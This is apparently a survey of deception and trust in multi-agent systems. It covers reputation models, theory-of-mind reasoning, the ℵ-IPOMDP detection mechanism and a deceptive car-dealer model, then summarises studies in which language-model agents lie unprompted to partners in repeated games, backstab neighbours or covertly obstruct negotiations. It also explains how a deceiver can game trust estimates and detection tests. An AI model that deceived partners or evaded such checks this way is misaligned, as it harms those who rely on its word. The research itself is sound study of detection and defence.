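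Salehi-Abari and White object that Kerr and Cohen's results don't show whether the trust models or the market's rules were at fault. They treat multiple accounts as an authentication problem, and DART assumes that every agent has one verified identity. This makes a trust model's faults easier to find. But a helper in an open system has to deal with both problems, so Kerr and Cohen's figures are the better guide to what it could lose.

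### Giving real help to get more

An agent that intends to cheat may first be a good partner. A did do nine small favours for B, and B was right to record them. They showed that A would spend a minute to keep B's goodwill, but this is only weak evidence that A would spend an hour to keep it.

A balance of favours limits the damage better than an average does. Suppose B uses Sen's formula with the more generous settings from the delivery example, under which a stranger has an even chance of getting a favour that takes B 8 minutes. After A's nine favours, B's balance is +18, so A has an even chance of getting a 26-minute favour and almost no chance of getting a 60-minute one. If A gets the 26-minute favour and disappears, B is 8 minutes worse off overall, no more than it would have risked on a stranger. A may still have gained, because its nine favours took it only 9 minutes.

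The same limit would stop B from helping an honest partner that had done B only small favours and suddenly needed an hour of B's time. If A can return under new names, it can take 8 minutes from B each time without doing any favours first. B can reduce this loss only by offering less to every stranger, including the honest ones.

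## Detecting a deceiver that reasons more deeply than its victim

The cheating sellers in Kerr and Cohen's market followed fixed plans and did not need to know how buyers used their records. A deceiver that knows this can plan around the trust model. Suppose helper B does favours for any agent whose beta estimate is at least 0.8. Agent A can also calculate this estimate. It keeps three small promises, which raises its estimate to 4/5, and then breaks a large one. Four more small favours, which A can do unasked, bring the estimate back to 8/10, and A can cheat again. More evidence doesn't protect B, because A controls what that evidence is.

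### Levels of theory of mind

Theory of mind is an agent's model of what another agent believes, wants and plans. Suppose A and B play rock-paper-scissors many times, mostly for pennies but occasionally for a pound. B counts A's past moves and plays whatever beats the most common one. A knows this, so it plays rock in the penny rounds, losing many of them to B's paper, and plays scissors when a pound is at stake. B's prediction of rock is reasonable given A's past moves, but A chose those moves to mislead B.

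Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, number the depths of such reasoning from −1:

- A level −1 agent reacts to the other agent's moves and has no model of it.
- A level 0 agent works out what the other is like from its past moves, and assumes that the other has no model of it in return.
- A level 1 agent treats the other as level 0, so it can predict what the other will conclude and influence it.
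- A level 2 agent treats the other as level 1 and expects to be misled.

In the example, B reasons at level 0 and A at level 1. At level 2, B would have foreseen that A would play scissors and played rock.

Reasoning more deeply about an opponent has diminishing returns. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated a bidding game and three versions of rock-paper-scissors. Agents that reasoned about what an opponent believed, or about what it believed they believed, clearly beat more limited opponents, but a further level of reasoning added little. An outmatched player in these games can also protect itself by moving at random. Its expected score is then zero against any opponent, but it can no longer exploit an opponent's habits.

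### Choosing among the wrong explanations

In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) designed a defence for agents that can't reason as deeply as their opponent. The defence extends the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP), which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi developed in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011).

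In the ordinary, non-interactive process, an agent can't see everything about its surroundings. It gives each possible state a probability, revises the probabilities after every observation, and chooses the action with the best expected reward over the rest of the task. The interactive version makes the other agent part of what is uncertain. Each possible opponent is a type, θ, defined by what it wants and what it believes. After every move the agent updates its beliefs:

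new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that θ would make this move

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the agent scales the results so that they add up to 1.

An opponent's beliefs may include beliefs about the agent's beliefs, and so on without end, so a practical agent stops at some level. In Alon and colleagues' model, a level k agent considers only opponents at level k − 1. It can't add a deeper reasoner to its list of possible opponent types, because that opponent has a complete model of the agent, and the agent would then have to model itself from the outside. But the probabilities the agent assigns to the listed types add up to 1, so some type always comes out as the likeliest, even if none fits.

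### Posing as a random partner

Alon and colleagues tested the defence in an ultimatum game of 12 rounds. In each round, A receives one unit of money and offers B a share of it, in steps of a tenth. They divide the money as proposed if B accepts, and neither gets anything if B refuses. A therefore needs B's consent to earn anything, and gains by hiding the largest share it would offer to get that consent.

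B is at level 0 and considers three types of sender. A random sender is equally likely to make any of the 11 possible offers, whatever B does. The other two are threshold senders, one wanting to keep at least 0.1 of each unit and the other at least 0.5. They usually start low, offer more after a refusal, and never go above an offer that B has accepted. Against a threshold sender, B does best to refuse low offers until the sender will go no higher. Alon and colleagues count these refusals as deception too, since they give the sender a false idea of what B would accept. Refusing a random sender's offers doesn't raise later ones, so B does best to accept them all.

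A level 1 sender exploits this by posing as a random sender. By the model's formulas, a threshold sender opens with an offer of 0.5 only about 1% of the time, compared with 9% for a random sender. That offer raises B's belief that the sender is random from one third to about 0.8. If A later offers more than B has already accepted, B permanently rules out both threshold types. A can then offer 0.1 every time, because a random sender is exactly as likely to produce that sequence as any other.

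In the simulations, the deceiver started with a fairly high offer and then cut its offers sharply. B thought throughout that the sender was most likely the random type. On average, a deceiver with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40% more than B expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more.

### Two tests that require no theory of the deceiver

Updating beliefs only compares the types with one another. The ℵ-mechanism also tests whether each type fits well enough on its own.

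The reward test compares B's total earnings so far with what B would have earned against that type. B simulates 200 games and finds the range between two percentiles of the simulated totals. A parameter ω sets the percentiles, so an ω of 0.1 gives the range from the 10th to the 90th. A type fails if B's real total is outside this range.

The pattern test looks at the moves themselves. If a type's moves don't depend on earlier ones, B can compare how often each move occurs with how often the type should make it, and accept the type if

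|observed frequency − expected frequency| ≤ δ × expected frequency

For types that react to earlier moves, B instead compresses the opponent's sequence of moves with gzip, a standard file-compression program, and checks whether the sequence shrinks about as much as 200 simulated sequences. A long run of identical offers shrinks much more than a varied one. The parameter δ now sets the percentiles for this comparison.

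If a type fails either test, B rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no type is left, B stops acting on its beliefs and switches to a fallback policy. In the ultimatum game, B refuses every offer from then on, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

Suppose A offers 0.5 once and 0.1 eleven times, and B accepts everything, ending up with 1.6 units. Twelve truly random offers would give B 6 units on average, and with ω at 0.1 the acceptable range is roughly 4.6 to 7.4. B knows that none of the senders on its list would be likely to leave it with 1.6 units, but it doesn't know what A wants or why A's first offer was so generous.

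This can work even if the deceiver knows about the tests, as Alon and colleagues assume it does. They compare the deceiver to a parasite that enters an ant colony looking like an ant but eats instead of working. To profit from the disguise, A has to stop imitating at some point. If A imitated a random sender perfectly, accepting everything would be the right response to its behavior, although B might have bargained for more if it had known A's real type.

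The same idea could help detect con men that repair their reputations between frauds. An agent that breaks one promise in ten at random has a 39% chance of breaking exactly one out of any given ten, and a chance of less than one in 10,000 of doing so in ten successive groups of ten. A con man that cheats on every tenth promise breaks exactly one in every group, so a helper could become suspicious of the regularity while its beta estimate was still about 0.9.

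### What B gains and loses in the ultimatum game

The table shows B's average reward per round. Alon and colleagues use 0.1, which they call the "sucker payoff", as the benchmark for a deceived receiver. In the most lenient settings, δ and ω are both 0.1, and higher values make the tests stricter.

| Sender | Without the mechanism | Most lenient settings | Stricter settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver that wants to keep at least 0.1 | 0.1 | About 0.2 | Above 0.1 in most cases |
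| Deceiver that wants to keep at least 0.5 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 | Below 0.1 |
| Genuinely random sender | 0.5 | About 0.4 | Lower still |

The deceivers still posed as random, but they varied their offers more and made some higher ones. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to B's fell by more than 40%. Most alarms came from the reward test.

The deceiver with the lower threshold stayed within the limits as long as this benefited it, then let the alarm end the game. The other deceiver had little reason to stay within them and soon triggered the alarm. With ω at 0.3, it would have had to offer about 0.45 on average over a full game, leaving it 0.55, only slightly more than the 0.5 it insists on. Alon and colleagues regard this as successful deterrence, since the sender earns much less. But B also earns less than if it had let itself be deceived.

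Even a deceiver that passes the tests can take some of its victim's reward. With ω at 0.1, A could leave B with 4.6 units instead of the expected 6 and still pass the final reward test. Stricter limits reduce this loss but also flag more innocent partners. At the final check alone, a truly random sender falls outside the range 20% of the time if ω is 0.1 and 60% of the time if it is 0.3, and B repeats the check after every round. Alon and colleagues found that the probability of a false alarm over the whole game was below one half at the most lenient settings and almost 1 at strict ones.

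At the most lenient settings, B gains about 0.1 per round against the deceiver with the lower threshold and loses about 0.1 per round against a random sender. The mechanism would therefore benefit B only if B met such deceivers more often than random senders. These figures support Alon and colleagues' description of the mechanism as overly aggressive.

### A bluff that a deeper player turns around

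In a second game, one player chooses a row and the other a column, and whatever one gains the other loses. A fair draw decides which of two payoff tables applies for all 12 rounds. The row player may know which table was drawn, but the column player does not. Neither player sees any payoffs until the end. The table entries are the row player's gains.

| Row | Table 1: left | Table 1: middle | Table 1: right | Table 2: left | Table 2: middle | Table 2: right |
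|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose Table 1 applies. An informed row player at level −1 expects the column player to choose at random, so it plays top, which would earn it 2 on average instead of 2/3. A level 0 column player infers that Table 1 applies and chooses the middle column, where nobody gains.

A level 1 row player opens with bottom, as if Table 2 applied. The column player then chooses left, expecting to lose nothing, and loses 4. The two players' rewards differed by 7 points on average, close to the 8 that a perfect bluff yields in a round.

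A level 2 column player sees through the bluff and chooses right, which earns it 2 each time the row player plays bottom. The level 1 row player can explain this only as chance mistakes, so it keeps bluffing and losing. With the ℵ-mechanism, the row player can tell from the pattern test that no level 0 column player would behave like this. The reward test doesn't help here because the payoffs are hidden. The row player falls back on minimax and chooses the row with the least bad worst outcome, which is top, the honest choice. The column player responds with the middle column, and both get 0.

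The alarm here protects a bluffer from a deeper reasoner, but it doesn't protect the level 0 player whom the bluffer had fooled. This setting also suits a defensive fallback, since the players have no joint gains to lose. Alon and colleagues report false alarms only for the ultimatum game.

### A deceiver built from theories of human deception

The ℵ-mechanism does not cover how a deceiver chooses a lie. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) modelled the deceiver's side in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*. They combined theory of mind with two accounts of human deception, which Sarkadi (2024) also describes in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*. Information Manipulation Theory 2 concerns how speakers select pieces of information from which a listener will infer the rest. Interpersonal Deception Theory concerns what helps or hinders a deceiver,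 such as the listener's trust, the deceiver's skill at communicating, and the mental effort involved.

In their example, a car dealer believes that a car is unsafe but wants a buyer to conclude that it is worth buying. The dealer knows that the buyer would buy a safe car. Like a GOLEM agent, it works out what the other would conclude from each thing it could say, and finds that "safe" would lead to a sale. It then estimates its chance of success:

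estimated success = trust × skill × confidence

Trust is how much the buyer trusts the dealer, skill is the dealer's ability to read that trust, and confidence is how sure the dealer is of its model of the buyer. If all three are 0.8, the estimate is 0.51. A reckless dealer lies when the estimate is at least 0.25. A cautious dealer requires at least 0.75, so if the three values are equal, each must be about 0.91.

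A credulous buyer believes what it hears if its trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical buyer does so only if its trust is at least 0.75. Below its threshold, either buyer believes the opposite of what it hears. At a trust of 0.8, even the sceptical buyer believes the dealer's lie.

The result is odd when the buyer is sceptical, with a trust level of only 0.4. The dealer's estimate drops to 0.26, so a cautious dealer truthfully says the car is unsafe. The buyer takes this for a lie, concludes that the car is safe and decides to buy it. Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception and warn that scepticism can harm the sceptic.

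The harm, though, comes from this buyer treating a doubtful report as proof of the contrary, whereas TRAVOS moves it towards "no information". A dealer that understood this habit could also mislead the buyer by deliberately telling the truth, but that would take a deeper theory of mind than Sarkadi and colleagues gave their agents.

Sarkadi and colleagues implemented the model in Jason, a programming language for agents with beliefs and goals, which automatically records where each belief came from. The implementation shows that a program can carry out this reasoning from the buyer's question to the buyer's final belief, but not how often such lies would succeed. They listed the outcomes of each combination of attitudes and ranges of trust and estimated success, but left open how an agent would measure trust, skill or confidence.

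They also left out mental effort. Interpersonal Deception Theory predicts that greater effort makes deceivers give themselves away, but under Information Manipulation Theory 2, lying takes no more effort than telling the truth. The buyer also cannot simulate the dealer's reasoning to catch a lie. *AVCORP* (2026) later applied communication theory and theory of mind to identifying and resisting deception.

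### What suspicion costs

The tests need little computing. With three types, 12 rounds and 200 simulated games, B has to generate 7,200 moves. Planning against another agent takes much more, because eleven possible offers and two possible answers per round allow more than 10¹⁶ different 12-round games. Alon and colleagues' deeper-reasoning agents therefore plan by sampling possible futures. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces the work to polynomial time, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The method predicts the other agent as if that agent could observe its surroundings fully, which is a good approximation only if that agent's sensors and movements are precise.

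B could instead try to reason more deeply, but its opponents may do the same. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* studies how deception drives this escalation in societies of agents. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), buyers learn to distort what their choices reveal about their preferences, and sellers learn to reinterpret or ignore those choices.

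Reasoning deeply can also lead an agent to see plots that don't exist. The 2024 study of paranoia gives the example of waving to a friend who doesn't wave back. The friend may not have seen you, may have chosen to ignore you, or may have followed you there to ignore you. In the study's simulations, agents that overestimated a sincere partner's sophistication suspected trickery and lost reward by overreacting.

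The ℵ-mechanism can make a similar mistake even when no deep reasoning is involved. A partner may fail the tests because it behaves erratically, because B's list of types was wrong, or because it was more generous than B expected. B then loses more by refusing all further offers than it would against a deceiver. After a false alarm halfway through the ultimatum game, B gives up about 3 units that a random sender would have given it over the last six rounds, compared with 0.6 from a deceiver offering 0.1 a round.

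Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence, and note that a warning might be enough if the agents could communicate. A helper that trades favours could also grant only small favours for a while after an alarm, as Sen's cautious reciprocators do with strangers. An honest partner could then regain the helper's trust, but so could a deceiver that had worked out how long the helper would stay cautious.

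## Language-model agents that lie to partners in repeated games

A language-model agent can lie even if nobody has programmed it to. It decides what to announce and what to do based on a written description of its situation. An experimenter may instruct the agent to deceive, tell it that lying is allowed, or not mention lying at all. A lie is unprompted only if the instructions neither ask for it nor permit it.

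Experimenters usually measure lying by having an agent announce its next move and then checking whether it makes that move. Schillo's agents also announced their moves, but a fixed probability determined whether they kept their word. An agent lies only if it believes its statement is false when making it, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that it lied. The agent may have meant what it announced and then changed its mind.

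### Comparing the plan, the announcement and the move

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, separated lies from changes of mind by asking agents for a private plan first. Their study, published in July 2026, tested GPT-5.2, Claude-Opus-4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick in groups of five. Each round had four steps:

1. Each agent privately writes down what it intends to do, what it will announce and how it will react to the others.
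2. The agents announce their moves one after another, and each sees the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent privately chooses its real move.
4. The agents learn what everyone announced, did and earned. They rate one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 and see their own ratings again in the next round.

The announcements are non-binding ("cheap talk"). Shi and colleagues count a premeditated lie when an agent plans one move, announces another and then makes the planned move. They count a change of mind when the agent announces the move it planned but then makes a different one.

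The groups played six games. In the diner's dilemma, for example, five diners split a bill equally. The expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10 to the diner. The cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5. Each diner gains $3 if all order the cheap dish and $2 if all order the expensive one. A diner who alone orders the expensive dish gains $6.80, while the others gain $1.80 each, so an agent can profit by persuading the others to order the cheap dish.

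The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model. Each figure covers 20 repetitions of ten rounds. The figure in brackets is the share of all announcements that were premeditated lies.

| Game | What each agent decides | GPT-5.2 | Claude-Opus-4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Whether to order the expensive dish | 97% (97%) | 27% (26%) | 98% (98%) |
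| El Farol bar | Whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% (16%) | 37% (27%) | 99% (99%) |
| Tragedy of the commons | How many fish to take from a lake that can collapse | 74% (40%) | 54% (48%) | 10% (3%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Whether to volunteer or leave it to someone else | 29% (1%) | 62% (28%) | 66% (57%) |
| Public goods | How many tokens to put into a shared pool | 26% (24%) | 20% (18%) | 88% (83%) |
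| Weakest link | How hard to work when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% (12%) | 0% (0%) | 25% (19%) |

No language model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude kept its word in every round of the weakest-link game and broke it in most rounds of the volunteer's dilemma. A trust model that gives each agent a single honesty value, as Schillo's does, would predict these agents badly if it learned the value in one game and used it in another.

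In the cases where agents broke their word most often, they had nearly always planned to break it. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer's dilemma, where almost all of its broken announcements were changes of mind.

The procedure may have made lies look more deliberate than they were. Before its real move, each agent saw its private plan and the reasons for it again, which may have encouraged it to stick to the plan. The plan is also text that the model wrote, and Shi and colleagues caution that it may not reflect the process that produced the move. When an agent announced something other than its plan and then did what it announced, as Claude did in 22% of its El Farol rounds, they treat this as an intention to deceive that the agent dropped. That label is doubtful, because the agent may have changed its plan after hearing the earlier speakers.

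### False announcements that harm nobody

In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama agents were about equally likely to order a different dish from the one they had announced. GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and each earned $2. Llama agents did the reverse, and each earned $2.99, almost the most that all five could earn at once. A helper would benefit from a partner that lied as Llama did.

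Llama's lies had worse results in the El Farol game. The agents nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home, perhaps to keep the others away. Two of them could have gone and earned $10 each, but the average payoff was one cent.

### How long the lying lasts

Only some groups became more honest over ten rounds. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round of the diner's dilemma, and Llama broke at least 83% in every round of the public goods game. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and 33% in the last.

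In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Its payoff stayed at $2, which means it kept ordering the expensive dish but mostly stopped announcing that it would order something else.

The public goods game shows the difference between honesty and generosity more clearly. Each player has five tokens, and the game multiplies whatever goes into the pool by 1.5 and shares it equally. If players put in c tokens on average, the average payoff is

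5 − c + 1.5c = 5 + c/2

Broken announcements fell from 97% to 5% for GPT-5.2 and from 100% to 8% for Claude. In the last round, GPT agents earned 5.03 on average, so they were contributing almost nothing, but they had learned to be honest about it. Claude agents earned 6.07, which means they had also begun to share, contributing about two tokens each.

The agents' trust ratings followed honesty. When Shi and colleagues mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude agents in the diner's dilemma, both kept ordering the expensive dish and earned $2. In one case they report, the share of false announcements fell from about 90% in the first round to zero by the fourth, while the average trust rating rose from about 1.3 to 4. A helper would be wrong to treat this rating as a sign of willingness to help.

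### What a liar gains from more generous partners

The next table shows average payoffs in the diner's dilemma when one agent used a different model from the other four and announced first. The last two columns show how often each side deceived.

| Single agent | Other four agents | Single agent's payoff | Others' payoff | Single agent deceived | Others deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | GPT-5.2 | $0.82 | $2.37 | 47% | 79% |
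| Llama-4-Maverick | Claude-Opus-4.6 | $0.02 | $2.62 | 55% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick | $4.15 | $2.60 | 68% | 88% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick | $5.99 | $1.95 | 55% | 85% |

A Claude agent earned $2 among other Claude agents and almost three times as much among Llama agents. Shi and colleagues explain such gaps by arguing that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts its own order to it, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk.

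The figures don't fit this explanation well. If the other four always ordered the expensive dish, the payoffs imply that the single Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT agents and 52% with Claude agents. Llama was therefore more generous to the group that lied less. The Claude agent among four Llama agents didn't depend on lying for its earnings either. Even if it earned the maximum of $6.80 in every round where it deceived, it must have averaged about $5 in the others.

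Much of the gain therefore seems to come from having partners that order cheaply, regardless of what anyone announces. An experimenter could measure how much lying adds by running the same groups without announcements. The pattern also depends on the make-up of the group. In a group of two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned $4.38 each, compared with $1.53 for the GPT agents.

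### How much depends on the prompt

The agents in Shi and colleagues' study lied without being told to, but they had no instruction to be honest and had a goal that lying could serve. The researchers told each agent to make a strategic decision that would maximize its outcome, and asked it separately what it planned to do and what it would announce. An agent could reasonably take this for a bluffing game like poker, where misleading the other players is part of playing well.

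Shi and colleagues warn against citing their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems. A deployed agent may have instructions about honesty, an owner accountable for its promises, and partners it will need again next month. Its stakes may be real, and its task description probably won't list a payoff for every move. Any of these differences could raise or lower the rate of lying.

The experiment is better evidence about what the models can do. Without being told to, they made a plan to mislead their partners and carried it out. The experiment also shows that a model's behavior in one situation is a poor guide to its behavior in another. A company that wants to know how often its agent will lie should therefore test it on the actual task, with the instructions and partner models it will have when deployed.

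### Permission to lie

A single addition to the prompt can change the rate considerably. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (June 2026), Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues had 20 agents run by gpt-5-mini compete for up to 40 turns. Each agent had factories, an army and about five neighbours. An agent could attack a neighbour whose army was weaker and take its factories. Polluting factories and armies used up a biosphere that all the agents shared, and everyone lost if it ran out. The experimenters also misled the agents into believing that green industry could restore the biosphere.

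In most versions of the game, agents declared to their neighbours whom they would attack next, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents did and distinguished three kinds of false declaration:

- **Bluff:** the agent threatens an attack and doesn't attack anyone.
- **Diversion:** it names one target and attacks another.
- **Backstab:** it declares peace and then attacks.

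Without permission to lie, the agents made false declarations 44% of the time. When the prompt allowed lying, the figure rose to 65%. Most of the increase came from diversions, which went from 17% to 34% of declarations.

The 44% probably overstates how often agents lied unprompted. Bhandary and colleagues didn't record private plans, so a change of mind counts as a lie. For example, an agent might honestly name a target, then find a turn later that the target has built a larger army. The comparison between the two conditions is more informative because such changes should occur in both. Most of the additional 21 percentage points are therefore probably real lies, told by agents that were permitted to lie.

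Backstabbing is the closest of the three to what an exploiter does to a helper, because the victim relies on a promise. It made up 0.4% to 2% of all declarations, including threats. That share could be low simply because agents rarely promised peace, so it doesn't show how often they kept such promises.

### A record of neighbours' truthfulness

In some runs, each agent also saw a summary of how well each neighbour's past declarations had matched its actions. Bhandary and colleagues call this reputation memory. The table compares end-of-game results for gpt-5-mini in June 2026.

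| Permission to lie | Reputation memory | Biosphere left | Agents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% | 26% |
| No | Yes | 54% | 32% |
| Yes | No | 46% | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 61% | 47% |

The record helped the agents survive. Backstabbing became rarer, but the overall rate of false declarations stayed about the same. The record may have helped because agents relied less on neighbours with bad records, but the study doesn't measure which declarations they believed.

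The biosphere ran out in 13% of runs without the record and in none with it. The published percentages are consistent with 30 runs of each kind, so the difference may be only four runs.

Survival was also better when agents were allowed to lie, and groups survived more often when agents could make declarations at all. The biosphere ran out in 40% of runs without declarations and 7% of runs with them, even though about half of the declarations were false. But on average only 35% of agents survived when they could make declarations, compared with 65% when they couldn't. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that declarations concentrated the attacks, which eliminated many agents and left fewer to use up the biosphere.

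### Agents that record, gossip and cut ties

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, had agents build the records themselves and decide how to use them. The main experiments, from May 2025, used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. The prompts told ten agents to be altruistic and the other ten to put their own gain first, even at others' expense, which is different from telling them to lie.

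The agents faced a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary scheme to save electricity, and an investment game. In the investment game, one agent promises how it will divide the proceeds, and another decides whether to hand over money on that promise. Any money handed over doubles, and the first agent then keeps its promise or takes more than it said it would. The investor is much like a helper deciding whether to believe that a favour will be returned.

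Each agent keeps a record of every partner it knows, consisting of a short description and a score from −1 to 1. It keeps another on itself, for how it thinks others see it. After an encounter, the language model makes a series of decisions without a fixed formula:

1. It updates its record of the partner and of itself.
2. It decides whether it is willing to deal with the partner again, and adds, keeps or cuts a link accordingly.
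3. It decides whether to gossip about the partner, and to whom.
4. The listener rates how credible the gossip is, considering the gossiper's reputation and how much earlier gossip was unreliable.
5. The listener updates its own record of the partner and may cut its link.

The table shows how often GPT-4o mini agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs. For the investment game, it shows the rate of successful investments.

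| What the agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Records only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the improvement depends on the records, and gossip adds only two to four percentage points. The complete system had a similar effect on other models in the prisoner's dilemma, raising cooperation from 10% to 95% for Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the GPT-4o mini groups, agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off those with bad ones, so an exploiter gradually ran out of partners.

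These results only weakly test whether reputation works against deception. Ren and colleagues gave listeners a way to discount false gossip, but no agent in their study deliberately spread any. In the electricity scheme, about 90% of the gossip was positive. Sen's believing reciprocators also did well until witnesses began to lie, and Zhu and colleagues' experiment, which included two lying witnesses, was a harder test than any of the studies here.

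The records may also work partly as reminders. After every encounter, an agent has to rate itself and its partners on trustworthiness, competence and willingness to help, which could make it more cooperative even if the scores were meaningless. Ren and colleagues didn't test this, but an experimenter could by replacing the scores with random numbers.

### Finding the adversary in a negotiation

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) included random scores of this kind in a study of repeated negotiations. Five parties negotiate over five issues in a company's project, each with four options. Every party values the options differently and has a private minimum, below which it would rather have no deal. They take turns proposing a complete deal, for at most 15 rounds. A deal passes if four of the five parties accept it, including the proposer.

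One party is secretly instructed to prevent any agreement while giving plausible reasons for its votes, and the study tests whether the other parties notice. Because the deception is instructed, it can't show how often agents would choose to obstruct a negotiation.

In the main setting, two honest parties are hard bargainers, which hold out for more than their minimum, and two are more willing to settle. A second setting has one hard bargainer and three willing parties. For each condition, the same parties played a sequence of 20 games, and Sarker and colleagues repeated the sequence ten times. Only the trust scores, from 0 to 1, carried over from one game to the next. Agents formed them in one of three ways:

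- **Beta reputation system:** the agent counts good and bad observations of each party, and a program applies Jøsang and Ismail's method with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
- **Rubric:** the agent calculates five set measures, such as how often a party rejected a deal that failed by a single vote.
- **Free judgment:** the agent chooses its own criteria.

An agent has identified the adversary if it trusts the adversary less than every other party. An agent that guessed would be right a quarter of the time. The table shows how often honest agents succeeded in the main setting, and the ranges cover agents with and without advice on using their scores.

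| Method | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Grok-4.1-Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation system | 89.5–95.4% | 89.5–95.4% |
| Rubric | 74.0–76.9% | 95.5–97.4% |
| Free judgment | 97.8–98.1% | 75.1–89.2% |

The beta system was second best for both models, so it is a sensible choice for a designer who doesn't know which method suits a model. The other methods did very well with one model and much worse with the other.

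The beta scores barely distinguished the adversary from a stranger, which this measure does not show. Agents reported many good observations of honest parties, whose scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, but few bad observations of the adversary, whose score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51. Every stranger starts at 0.5. A helper that compared the parties' scores would still pick out the adversary, but one that refused only agents with scores below 0.4 would treat it like any newcomer.

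Detection rates also varied with the model playing the adversary. When agents used free judgment and had advice on using their scores, they identified a Gemini adversary in 97% to 99% of assessments and a Grok adversary in 89% to 96%.

### Why correct trust did not ensure agreement

Honest agents often failed to reach a deal even when they knew who the adversary was. The table shows how often Grok-4.1-Fast agents agreed in the setting with one hard bargainer. Some agents received only their scores, and others also received advice on how to use them when proposing and voting.

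| Trust scores | Advice on using them | Games ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 45.5% |
| Beta reputation system | No | 35.5% |
| Free judgment | No | 45.0% |
| Beta reputation system | Yes | 68.5% |
| Free judgment | Yes | 68.5% |
| Always 0.5 | Yes | 49.0% |
| Random | Yes | 55.5% |

Accurate scores didn't help without advice, and advice helped much less when the scores carried no information. The agents needed both.

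Sarker and colleagues tested whether advice helped by leading agents to form better scores. They took the beta scores agents had formed without advice and gave them to agents with advice. Agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%, almost as high as when agents formed their own scores with advice. The original scores had therefore been good enough, but the agents had failed to use them. Sarker and colleagues call this loss the trust–agreement gap.

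The voting rule explains much of it. A deal can pass with one rejection, but the adversary usually casts it, so every honest party has to accept. In the main setting, about 90% of the failed games among Gemini agents with trust scores included an honest party's proposal that met every honest party's minimum but failed because one hard bargainer joined the adversary in rejecting it. For Grok, the share was up to 48%. The hard bargainer had usually identified the adversary, but it rarely recognised in its private reasoning (0.8% of cases) that its own vote would decide the result. Some hard bargainers reasoned that the deal would fail anyway because the adversary was bound to reject it.

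With advice, Grok's hard bargainers settled more often with parties they trusted. Those that settled were also more likely to cite the adversary's continued obstruction as a reason. Gemini agents identified the adversary very reliably by free judgment, but they mostly disregarded their trust when voting. No form of trust significantly changed how often they agreed in the main setting, and their largest improvement in the other setting was from 36.5% to 52.5%.

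Some failures reflected the difficulty of finding an acceptable deal rather than a failure to use trust. Only 7 to 10 of the 1,024 possible deals in each game met every honest party's minimum, and the parties had to find one without seeing each other's values.

This gap could not arise in Sen's delivery experiments, because a formula turned each balance directly into a chance of helping. A language-model agent has to work out for itself how a low score should affect its decision. A designer could let the model do the scoring and fix the response by rule, for example by having the agent refuse large favours to the partner it trusts least. But even if all the partners were honest, this rule would deny one of them help for no good reason.

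## Deception and reputation in markets of language-model agents

In the repeated games, agents could usually see after each round whether a partner had kept its word. Deception is harder to detect in a market. A buyer may discover that a battery is poor only after paying for it, and may never discover whether a shirt is really organic cotton. A customer may also believe a shop's agent that falsely says the rules forbid a refund. Three studies from 2026 put language-model agents in these situations.

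### Ratings that never cost a seller a sale

Lei and colleagues (May 2026) simulated an online market in which ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds. Every agent ran on GPT-4o, so the experiment can't show how models differ.

Each round, a seller has $18 to spend on making good products for $4 each or poor ones for $2. It can advertise either kind as good or poor, and the platform prices anything advertised as good at $8 and anything advertised as poor at $3.

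| Real quality | Advertised quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | $4 | $4 |
| Poor | Poor | $1 | $1 |
| Poor | Good | $6 | −$4 |

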